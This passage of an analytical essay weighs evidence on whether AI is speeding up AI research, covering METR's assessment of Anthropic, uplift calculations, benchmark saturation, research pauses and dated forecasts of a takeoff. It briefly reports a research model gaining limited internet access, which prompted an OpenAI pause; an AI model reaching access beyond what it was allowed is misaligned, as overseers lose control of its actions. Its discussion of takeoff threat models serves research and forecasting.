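The newest models still fall short of full automation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Mythos could fully automate AI research. Because these tests differ from the earlier ones, they can't show whether the gap in open-ended work is closing.

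Repeating the same kind of test would show this and provide evidence about forecasts with dates. Suppose someone gives a 40% probability to AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028. A result like Epoch's in 2026 might have a probability of 0.9 if the forecast is right and 0.97 if it is wrong, which would lower the estimate only to 38%. Suppose the best models at the end of 2027 still reach no more than 15% of the gain from a new human method. That result might have a probability of 0.15 if the forecast is right and 0.6 if it is wrong, which would lower the estimate from 38% to about 13%.

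Each repeat would need a new invention that the models had not seen, since Astra and Fable 5.1 have already shown how quickly a published one gets into the training data. Running TasteVal on the same models would also help. If they kept getting more efficient at choosing experiments but still couldn't match new human methods, that would be good evidence that getting better at optimisation doesn't by itself bring the ability to invent.

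## Has AI development sped up, and is the speed-up sustaining itself?

An AI that can't do research alone may still help people improve AI models faster. If companies used AI heavily in their research and progress didn't speed up at all, that would be the plainest evidence against fast recursive self-improvement, because every version of the claim requires AI to speed up AI research. For most of 2026, outsiders had to rely on released models and what the companies chose to publish to judge whether progress had sped up. In November, METR reported what it had found inside one of the companies.

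### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a speed-up of around 1.3 times or 3 times. The investigation began on August 12 and ended on October 29, and it took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the assessment.

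The main published evidence of a speed-up comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) redraws METR's graph using a recent trend of about 29 points a year, which would put the earlier trend at about 15.

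This estimate depends on how METR does the analysis. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In the first case, part of the apparent acceleration would be an error. However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own leading indicators, which is consistent with the higher figure.

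METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the old pace is 1, that means AI adds about 0.7 and other causes add about 0.2. METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It found no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the details, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public can partly check the AECI trend but has to take the 80% estimate largely on trust.

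Bot Mutiny also reports METR's finding that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. So the pace roughly doubled while people still did or directed the most important work.

### What the public could see

Six weeks before METR's report, Naam looked at public data and found no sign of runaway acceleration. The two findings are partly compatible, because a single doubling of the pace isn't runaway acceleration, and Naam accepted that AI was already helping to improve AI. But METR's central estimate is evidence against a feedback loop as weak as the one Naam calculated.

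Part of the difference comes from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone can be read as showing a single jump in early 2026, when Anthropic introduced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, and no other change in the rate of progress. The internal models make that reading hard to believe, because their capabilities keep rising steeply after the jump. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

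If a company always releases its models three months after finishing them, the public trend is three months late but just as steep, so unreleased models aren't by themselves evidence of an acceleration. The public misses an acceleration only if the delay grows or the newest and best models are still inside the company.

Mixing public and internal models could also make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose models improve by a steady 15 points a year and always come out three months after the company finishes them. If someone measures the past year's gain from a public model, dated by its release, to an internal one, dated by its completion, the gain includes fifteen months of progress, and the pace appears to be 1.25 times what it was. An error of this size could not produce 1.9 by itself, but it would matter if the true figure were near 1.4.

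A jump also has different implications from a faster trend, because a company gets a jump by training an unusually large model, which it can't do every few months. dprkay fitted the AECI data with both a jump at Mythos and a change in slope afterwards. The later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the effect of using Mythos took ten weeks to show. This combination fits the data quite well, so some of the past year's gain may have come from the jump, but progress still sped up considerably.

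### Why did the pace change in late 2025?

The AECI trend changed in October 2025, before AI coding agents became much better during 2026. METR accepts that other factors probably influenced the acceleration at first, but thinks AI later became the main reason the faster pace continued.

Alternatively, Anthropic may have been late to a change that had already happened elsewhere. In 2024, developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models that reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted results that Epoch had held back. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models.

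After METR's report came out, nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, broke the trend down by company. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and then held steady, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once, whereas if AI agents were driving the second speed-up, one might expect the pace at the frontier to have quadrupled. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's doubling, because agents were not good enough in 2024, so nostalgebraist asks why anyone should credit them for Anthropic's.

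This serious alternative would explain the date of the change better than AI agents do. It is weaker at explaining why the pace would still be high a year later if ideas are getting harder to find. Sparse data also make it hard to tell a steady pace from a slowly rising one. METR's interviews and internal figures might settle the matter, but the evidence for its 80% figure is mostly redacted.

Another possibility is that the extra progress came partly from chips. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but research also needs compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company will also give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which

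software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Suppose AI doubles the effective labour, and Anthropic doubles its research compute in response. The extra labour multiplies the pace by 1.46 and the extra chips multiply it by 1.37, so together they double it. Labour accounts for 55% of this doubling on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labour, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

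Whether to subtract the extra chips' contribution depends on the claim. Claim (a) is about AI's effect on the pace of research, and the chips are part of that effect because Anthropic might never have moved them without AI. Claim (b) is about progress that keeps speeding up when outside inputs stop growing, so testing it requires subtracting the chips' contribution.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

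AI has to make researchers far more than twice as productive to double the pace of progress, because researchers are only one of several inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates the required productivity gain in three steps.

The first step separates software from training compute, because both drive capability growth but only software has sped up. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, software must now contribute three for the total to double from two to four. If software used to contribute two thirds of the growth, it must speed up 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

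The second step separates labour from the compute used in experiments. Cotra assumes they matter equally, so the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Speeding it up by a factor of 2 to 3 therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. At a faster pace, researchers use up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain that pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the uplift may need to be about 10.

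The third step affects the result most, and Jones's equation gives the size of the effect. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year, the returns to research are 1, and nobody duplicates work. After six months at double the pace, software is √3, or about 1.7, times as efficient as it would have been at the old pace. Keeping up the doubled pace then takes 1.7 times as much research effort, and so three times as much labour if the growth of research compute hasn't changed. The fourfold uplift therefore becomes twelvefold. If software progress has tripled in speed, the same calculation turns the ninefold uplift into an 81-fold one.

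Nobody reports an uplift of 81, so either software progress has sped up by a factor closer to 2 than 3, or researchers also received more chips, or the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly than this example assumes. For instance, if Anthropic raised its research compute to twice the old trend, the required uplift would fall from 12 to 6. Cotra's 10 is therefore a reasonable middle value, but the true figure could be far from it.

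Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models. The agreement is encouraging, although such reports have been unreliable before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a company with a fourfold uplift would be as well off with no AI if each employee could do four hours of work every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, thought in the spring of 2026 that even a fourfold uplift was very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, so METR's finding was well above at least one well-informed person's prediction.

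Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her arithmetic also supports a more sceptical view. If doubling the pace takes a tenfold uplift, and the uplift must keep rising to hold that pace, then a lot of extra labour produces little extra progress. The acceleration compounds only if each gain in capability raises the uplift by more than is needed to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Her arithmetic can't be used to test this, because it assumes a pace and works out the uplift behind it.

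### Code and tokens

Company figures on AI use are much larger than twofold. Anthropic's engineers, for example, merge about eight times as much code as they did before 2025, and Claude writes most of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026) infers a twofold uplift from the eightfold figure by assuming that each line is as good and as concise as the code people used to write, but others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

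More code could speed up research only where writing code was holding it back. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with three spent on coding and seven on planning, waiting for experiments and interpreting them. If AI writes the code eight times as fast, the project still takes about 7.4 weeks, a speed-up of only 1.36 times. The engineers might use the time they save to write tools and run extra tests, which would produce even more code without necessarily improving the next model.

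Speed tests can be misleading in the same way. Tom's Hardware describes an internal test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The speed-up grew about seventeenfold in eleven months, while the pace of AECI growth only about doubled. Experts have presumably worked more on a company's real training code than on the test code, so models have less room to speed it up.

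The share of research that AI leads is a better measure than lines of code, because leading research includes deciding what to do. Anthropic's figure for August 2026 was 26%. But like lines of code, this share doesn't show how much faster research is going. Anthropic would report the same 26% whether AI did that work ten times as fast as people or at the same speed for less money.

OpenAI's published figures show that its research staff use AI heavily. The share of its research compute going to internal coding has risen a hundredfold. By dprkay's reading of OpenAI's graph, daily token spending at the 90th percentile of researchers doubled between July 10 and August 15, to about $7,500. These figures measure costs rather than progress. If spending doubles in five weeks but the rate of progress doesn't, each dollar buys less progress.

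OpenAI has also estimated the length of tasks its AI can complete in real internal work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares this estimate with what benchmarks imply. Extrapolating from ECI scores suggests that by September 2026 the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

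This gap is large partly because of the 80% standard. Some of the requests people give AI are vague or impossible, which Naam lists as an objection. If 15% of requests were impossible, the AI would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which it might manage only on very short tasks. Anthropic's models may also be further ahead. The slow growth matters more than the gap, because a constant share of impossible requests doesn't explain it as easily. It suggests that progress on benchmarks may have sped up more than progress on everyday research.

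### Discoveries that anyone can count

If AI is making research faster, discoveries should become more frequent, at least in fields where AI is useful. METR studied this in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). AI agents collected records of discoveries in several fields, and METR looked for a change in the trend around January 2026.

Discoveries of security flaws rose sharply. People reported 6 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in all of 2025, and 39 by early August 2026. AI definitely found 18 of those 39. Reports for cURL, a tool for transferring data, went from 9 in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. In one database, the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose 10% over six months, while the total number of flaws rose 45%. This gap may close, since attackers often exploit a flaw long after its discovery, but some of the new discoveries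 are probably less important.

Mathematics had probably sped up too. The number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, and AI helped solve two problems and part of a third from existing, well-known lists.

METR found no clear acceleration in the third group, improvements to algorithms, which is the most relevant to self-improvement. It followed seven long-running records, including the NanoGPT contest, the chess program Stockfish and a commercial program for solving optimisation problems. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013. In that time, its developers credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. An AI system set a speed record for training a small image classifier, cutting the time by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

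METR found this puzzling, since researchers had shown in January that a simple AI method could improve on the best known results for five optimisation problems at trivial cost. One possible explanation is that people have spent far more using AI to find security flaws than to improve chess programs. AI companies may also keep better algorithms to themselves, and Anthropic has deliberately limited how much its public model, Claude Fable 5, helps develop frontier models. Public contests are therefore a poor guide to progress inside these companies.

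Still, if AI had become generally good at improving algorithms, some of the seven records should have shown it. The result is moderate evidence that, up to August 2026, AI's help with algorithms was narrow or expensive, or needed the resources of a large company. It is only weak evidence about the best models since then.

### Four explanations for a doubling

The evidence from Anthropic makes it unlikely that AI has no effect on the pace of AI research. Claim (a) has therefore passed a test it could have failed. A doubling is much weaker evidence for claim (b), because at least four processes could produce one.

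On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic may have moved to a faster but steady pace after a one-time boost from a better training method. AI feedback can have a similar effect. A constant loop gain of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace, which then stays at that level as long as staff and chips keep growing at their usual rates.

The doubling may instead be one of the temporary growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of computing. If that share starts at 1%, a company can raise it tenfold to 10%, but a second tenfold increase would leave almost nothing for other training. After that, computing for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast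 as the company's total computing.

A third possibility is that progress has accelerated only on tasks whose results are easy to check. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and the AECI is based on benchmarks, which models are increasingly saturating. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad capabilities that most of the economy needs.

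Whether a narrow acceleration rules out a takeoff depends on which abilities are accelerating, because the feedback loop needs only the abilities that improve AI. If success at all of these is easy to check, AI research could advance quickly while AI remained unreliable at managing a shop or running a hospital. If they include inventing new training methods, and AI improves only at tuning existing ones, the loop will weaken as the gains from tuning run out. The tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that this is a real risk at present.

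The last possibility is acceleration that sustains itself. Even a perfectly measured doubling could not have established self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's staff and chips grew throughout the period METR studied.

### What the next year could show

These explanations make different predictions for the year to October 2027. The table starts with the AECI rising at 29 points a year. It assumes that the pace would fall steadily back to 15 points a year if the speed-up was a spurt, and would double over the year if the speed-up was self-sustaining.

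| Explanation | AECI gain, first six months | AECI gain, next six months | Open-ended research |
|---|---|---|---|
| New steady pace | 14.5 | 14.5 | Improves steadily |
| Temporary spurt | 13 | 9 | Slows down as well |
| Checkable tasks only | 14.5 or more | 14.5 or more | Improves no faster than before 2026 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 17 | 25 | Speeds up as well |

The AECI alone may not be enough to distinguish these three scenarios. The totals in the table are 22 points for a spurt, 29 for a steady pace and 42 for self-sustaining acceleration. METR's interval for the past year, from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace, corresponds to between 23 and 43 points, and an interval that wide would cover nearly the whole range. More models and harder benchmarks would shrink the interval. Repeated tests of open-ended research would help more, because the AECI can't distinguish a narrow acceleration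 from a broad one.

A pace that kept rising would not prove claim (b) either. With a loop gain of 0.9, the pace could double in the second year while chips and staff kept growing, but it would still level off later. To test the claim, researchers would have to subtract the effect of the added chips or find a team whose chips and staff had stayed level.

The clearest evidence against a takeoff would be a flat or falling pace of progress while AI takes over much more of the research. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that full automation will bring a fast takeoff, meaning one within a year. Suppose also that AI's share of Anthropic's research rises from about a quarter to well over half by October 2027. The probabilities below are illustrative.

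| Pace of progress by October 2027 | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | New probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still about double the old pace | 0.10 | 0.40 | 14% |
| Back near the old pace | 0.03 | 0.20 | 9% |
| Rising, but only on checkable tasks | 0.27 | 0.25 | 42% |
| Rising on open-ended research too | 0.60 | 0.15 | 73% |

A return to the old pace would lower the probability of fast recursive self-improvement the most. A steady doubled pace would lower it almost as much, even though a company could truthfully say that progress was twice as fast as before. A narrow acceleration would barely change the estimate, because it could be either an early stage of a takeoff or a sign that AI's contribution has stopped at tuning.

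All of this assumes that AI's share of the research rises as supposed. If it stayed near a quarter, people who expect a takeoff only after full automation would not be surprised by a flat pace. They should hardly change their estimates, though they would have more reason to expect the takeoff later. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. If that happens, the pace of progress in late 2027 and 2028 will be a far better test than anything measured so far.

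## What would make a negative result hard to explain away?

If AI is doing most AI research by 2028 and no takeoff follows, people who expected one will look for an explanation. Companies might have paused, or a new law might have held them back. These would be defeaters in Chalmers's sense because they prevent a takeoff, whereas secrecy and easy benchmarks would only hide one. Outsiders can check most of these explanations, and people can agree beforehand how much allowance to make for each.

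In the earlier example, 18 months without a takeoff after confirmed automation, even with plenty of chips, lowered the probability of the claim from 40% to 2%. The table shows how much weaker this evidence becomes if one thing goes wrong. The numbers are illustrative, and in every row the probability of seeing no takeoff is 0.90 if the claim is false.

| What went wrong | Probability of silence if the claim is true | New probability of the claim |
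|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03 | 2% |
| Research stopped for 25 days and nobody extended the deadline | 0.06 | 4% |
| Research stopped for 9 of the 18 months | 0.60 | 31% |
| Laws limited sales, and observers looked only at economic growth | 0.80 | 37% |
| The company published nothing and let nobody in | 0.60 | 31% |
| An evaluator had access but could publish only headline conclusions | 0.10 | 7% |
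| Observers relied on saturated benchmarks | 0.70 | 34% |

### Pauses and laws

OpenAI paused work twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, and from September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The pauses lasted about 25 days in total, so the simplest correction is to add 25 days to any deadline. This correction matters most late in a takeoff. By Chan and colleagues' figures, the eighth doubling of software efficiency takes about three weeks, so a 25-day pause could hide a whole doubling until work resumed.

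Anthropic may have gone further. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily list of AI news, links to an Ars Technica report that Anthropic has put its next training run on hold and now requires a 14-day wait for AI self-improvement. If the wait applied to every round of improvement, no round could take less than 14 days. If each round doubles capability and takes a month without the wait, capability grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Adding 14 days to each round reduces that to about 300-fold. A 300-fold rise would still be obvious, so a wait of this length is a weak explanation for seeing no takeoff at all.

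A pause of many months is a better excuse for a negative result, because it stops the test. It may also be evidence of a takeoff, since a company might pause because its AI had begun to improve alarmingly fast. Suppose a long pause has a probability of 0.45 if a takeoff is beginning and 0.20 if it isn't. Seeing one should then raise a 40% estimate to 60%. But a model that gets onto the internet could prompt a pause whether or not a takeoff is near, so OpenAI's September pause is weak evidence either way. If only one company pauses, the test continues at its rivals.

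Laws are easier to allow for because they are public and dated. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI that could do all the research from AI that does it, and note that regulation or slow adoption might keep people doing research even after AI could replace them. In that case, full automation has not happened and the test has not started. A law that only limits what companies may sell would hardly affect their internal research, but it could hold down economic growth, so weak growth figures would be almost no evidence against a takeoff.

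### Progress that outsiders can't see

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that the company did not plan to release. Someone who followed only product launches would have missed it. Brinsa points to a better date, the day most of Anthropic's employees could start using a model. Using that date would put released and unreleased models on one timeline, and a company could publish it without revealing how it built the models.

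In its inspection, METR could publish its main conclusions freely and state where redactions mattered, but it did not try the unreleased models itself. Brinsa quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. That argument would be stronger if a takeoff began, because the details would be worth more. A company that had stalled might want secrecy for a different reason, such as keeping its investors. So outsiders need to settle the terms of access before anyone knows the result.

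An evaluator's headline conclusions may be nearly enough for a negative result. If an evaluator who had seen the data reported that progress was no longer speeding up, that would rule out most versions of a hidden takeoff, even if every number in the report were redacted. The table's 7% depends on this reasoning and on the assumption that the evaluator can see every important project.

### Benchmarks that run out

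Benchmarks can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose each ten-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index multiplies a model's odds of success on some benchmark by four. A model that starts at 50% goes to 80%, 94%, 98.5% and then 99.6%. The four gains in capability are equal, but the last adds only about one percentage point. If 3% of the benchmark's official answers are wrong, it can't measure the last two gains properly.

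Benchmark saturation has already affected safety decisions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document, observes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research have saturated, and that the company rates the risk from automated research as "low" with less conviction than before. A saturated benchmark provides almost no evidence against a takeoff. Evaluators can address this by continuing to add tests on which the best models score between 20% and 80%, and by recording the cost of reaching a given score, which can keep falling after the score has stopped rising.

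Even good benchmarks lag behind research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that by the time scores show faster progress, the research behind the tested models is over. A flat trend in December may reflect research done in the summer.

### Figures that companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the data they most want from AI companies, choosing figures that they think companies could feasibly make public.

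A negative result would be harder to explain away if we knew how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside AI companies. Outside estimates differ so much that they allow a loop gain from about 0.2 to 1.2, and acceleration is self-sustaining only above 1. While the growth rate is this uncertain, no result at a company could show whether self-sustaining acceleration had failed or succeeded.

The second is how research spending divides between people, data, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates of r appeared earlier, guess that computing takes 59% to 75% of the money. If it takes two thirds, and each input matters in proportion to its cost, then on a fixed stock of chips r falls to a third of its measured value. Their central estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and their other estimates also fall below 1. If people accounted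 for 60% of the cost instead, the same estimate would be 1.13. A single figure from a company's accounts could therefore determine whether the central estimate is above or below 1, though cost shares reliably show how much each input matters only if the company divides its budget sensibly.

The third is a direct measure of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced. If people make as many advances as they used to and AI makes half of the new total, the pace has doubled. The measure would have to weight the advances, because twenty small adjustments may be worth less than one new training method. A company could weight each advance by the computing it saves.

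Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an easier substitute, asking managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff or twice the compute. Suppose a manager says it would go 20% faster with twice the staff and 50% faster with twice the compute. A tenfold labour uplift is about 3.3 doublings, so by this answer it would multiply the pace by about 1.8. That is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, which would be some reason to trust the manager.

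But managers can judge small changes better than enormous ones, and even a correct answer about doubling the staff would be weak evidence about a workforce of millions. Asking the same managers every few months would be more useful. If the benefit of extra staff dropped from 20% to 5% while the benefit of extra compute rose, chips would be becoming the bottleneck.

### Experiments

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, doubt that more data of the existing kind will settle the dispute, because the growth model behind most estimates comes from economies where research inputs grow by a few percent a year. They propose experiments instead.

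One set of experiments would measure how much software progress comes from better training data and how much from better algorithms. If data explained most of it, the proposers would think a takeoff less likely. A second set would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare what they discover. If results rise with compute to the power of 0.45, as in Tadepalli's model, ten times the compute should bring 2.8 times the results. If it brought seven times the results, the power would be about 0.85, and extra researchers could add little without more chips. A third set would test how often an algorithm that does well in small training runs also does well in large ones.

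Ho and Whitfill concede that the last kind needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. Randomised budgets are more practical, but results from individual researchers with small budgets may not generalise well to a company with millions of AI workers.

A commenter doubted that Ho and Whitfill's experiments would reveal anything that existing machine learning research did not already cover. The commenter would rather study the real tasks that AI has to take over and the barriers to automating them, such as how much data a model needs to learn something and whether it can keep learning on the job. Those studies would help show when full automation will arrive, while the experiments bear on what happens afterwards. A convincing negative result needs both, because the test begins only at full automation, and without the commenter's studies nobody can be sure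 that point has been reached.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Stating a threshold in advance stops people from choosing the standard after they have seen the result. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly capable models, sets a threshold for automated research that, according to Zinner, can be met in two ways. A model could stand in for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic could "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning one year brings what two years would have brought at a baseline pace.

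The baseline is either the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help, whichever is faster. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration. This definition is fairly careful because it specifies a size, a comparison and a cause.

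The evidence has been weaker than the definition. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and had counted one missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. Anthropic revised the threshold before its next report, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026).

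In the public version of that report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below 2 in the private version. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, whose calculation gave 1.97, thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

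The public wording was true, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2. A value of 1.2 would have been a reason to doubt that a strong feedback loop was under way, but 1.97 is not. A company that reports only whether its result is above or below a threshold leaves out most of the evidence.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) called it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, although according to Zinner most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra concluded from METR's wider assessment that Anthropic had crossed it by November. On November 9 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it announced in a securities filing that it had met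 the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Acting on an expectation makes sense for safety, because waiting for proof could mean acting too late. But this expectation is a poor test of the theory, because Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or by when, so no observation could show that it was wrong.

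The number 2 is also in the middle of METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so measurement error could put the same company on either side of it. A fairer test would have two cutoffs. With the old pace at about 15 AECI points a year, observers might agree that fewer than 20 points in the next year counts against continued acceleration, that more than 45 counts in favour, and that anything in between is inconclusive. Now that Anthropic has met the threshold, its policy calls for recording critical AI development activity, and those records could help by letting an evaluator check afterwards what the AI had done.

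### Forecasts with deadlines

METR's findings prompted several people to publish dated forecasts. The boldest came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". An SAR is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028.

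Christiano, who predicted a gradual takeoff in 2018, is now close to them. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on November 16, he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at "maybe a 1/3" if development does not slow. Two days later, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised but not shocked if, without any slowdown, nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028.

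In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the more sceptical Ege Erdil disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel himself expects superintelligence by 2030, as he writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Earlier, in May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the probability of fully autonomous AI research and development by the end of 2028 above 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026).

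| Forecaster | Event | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1/3 | Mid-November 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | "Likely" | End of 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% | End of 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% | End of 2027 |
| Clark | Fully autonomous AI R&D | Over 60% | End of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI above any human expert | Over 50% | End of 2028 |
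| Erdil | AI above any human expert | About 20% | End of 2028 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | Expected | 2030 |

A forecast of one in three is not wrong just because the event doesn't happen. If November 2027 passes without superintelligence, Christiano will have given that outcome a probability of 0.67, compared with 0.95 from someone who gave superintelligence a 5% chance. The ratio of 0.7 would be mild evidence against Christiano's forecast. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts are further apart. If Kokotajlo's figure is 60%, the end of 2028 without such an AI would favour Erdil by two to one, and its arrival would favour Kokotajlo by three to one. Neither result would be decisive, and Patel reports that both men consider the difference between their probabilities fairly small.

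The clearest miss would be if 2027 ended with no SAR, because all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project called one likely that year. Mowshowitz warns that when progress is exponential, small changes in the acceleration can shift a date a lot, so an SAR in March 2028 would be a much smaller miss than none by 2030. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median date for an SAR was February 2027. If that month passes without one, half of those runs will have predicted an SAR too early, though Lifland and colleagues don't rely on this version of the model alone.

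No company will dismiss all its researchers to test whether it has an SAR, so the forecasters would need to name a substitute test, such as whether an AI can run a line of research for three months without human help and do better than a strong team working without AI.

They also need to define "substantial deliberate slowdown". By early December 2026 Anthropic had reportedly begun a pause, and AI Forecast Ledger lists a TechCrunch report that OpenAI had joined Anthropic's call for slower development without committing to concrete measures. If any pause voids the forecasts, nothing can count against them. One reasonable rule would extend the deadline by the length of any pause of up to three months, and cancel the forecast if the pause lasted longer. A cancelled forecast should count as neither a success nor a failure.

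The AI Futures Project has already missed once, by forecasting too slow a speed-up, where sceptics would expect its forecasts to be too fast. Less than three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of its model gave under 4% to AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues now take METR's findings to imply a speed-up of that size. They treat the surprise as evidence that their model was too slow, but it should also make them question the measurement. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 90% of the time if it were right and 15% of the time if the true speed-up were clearly lower. Someone who started at 4% should then give only a 20% chance to a speed-up that large. The forecasters may sensibly have trusted their model less than its 4% implies, but that would also be a reason to give less weight to the dates it now produces.

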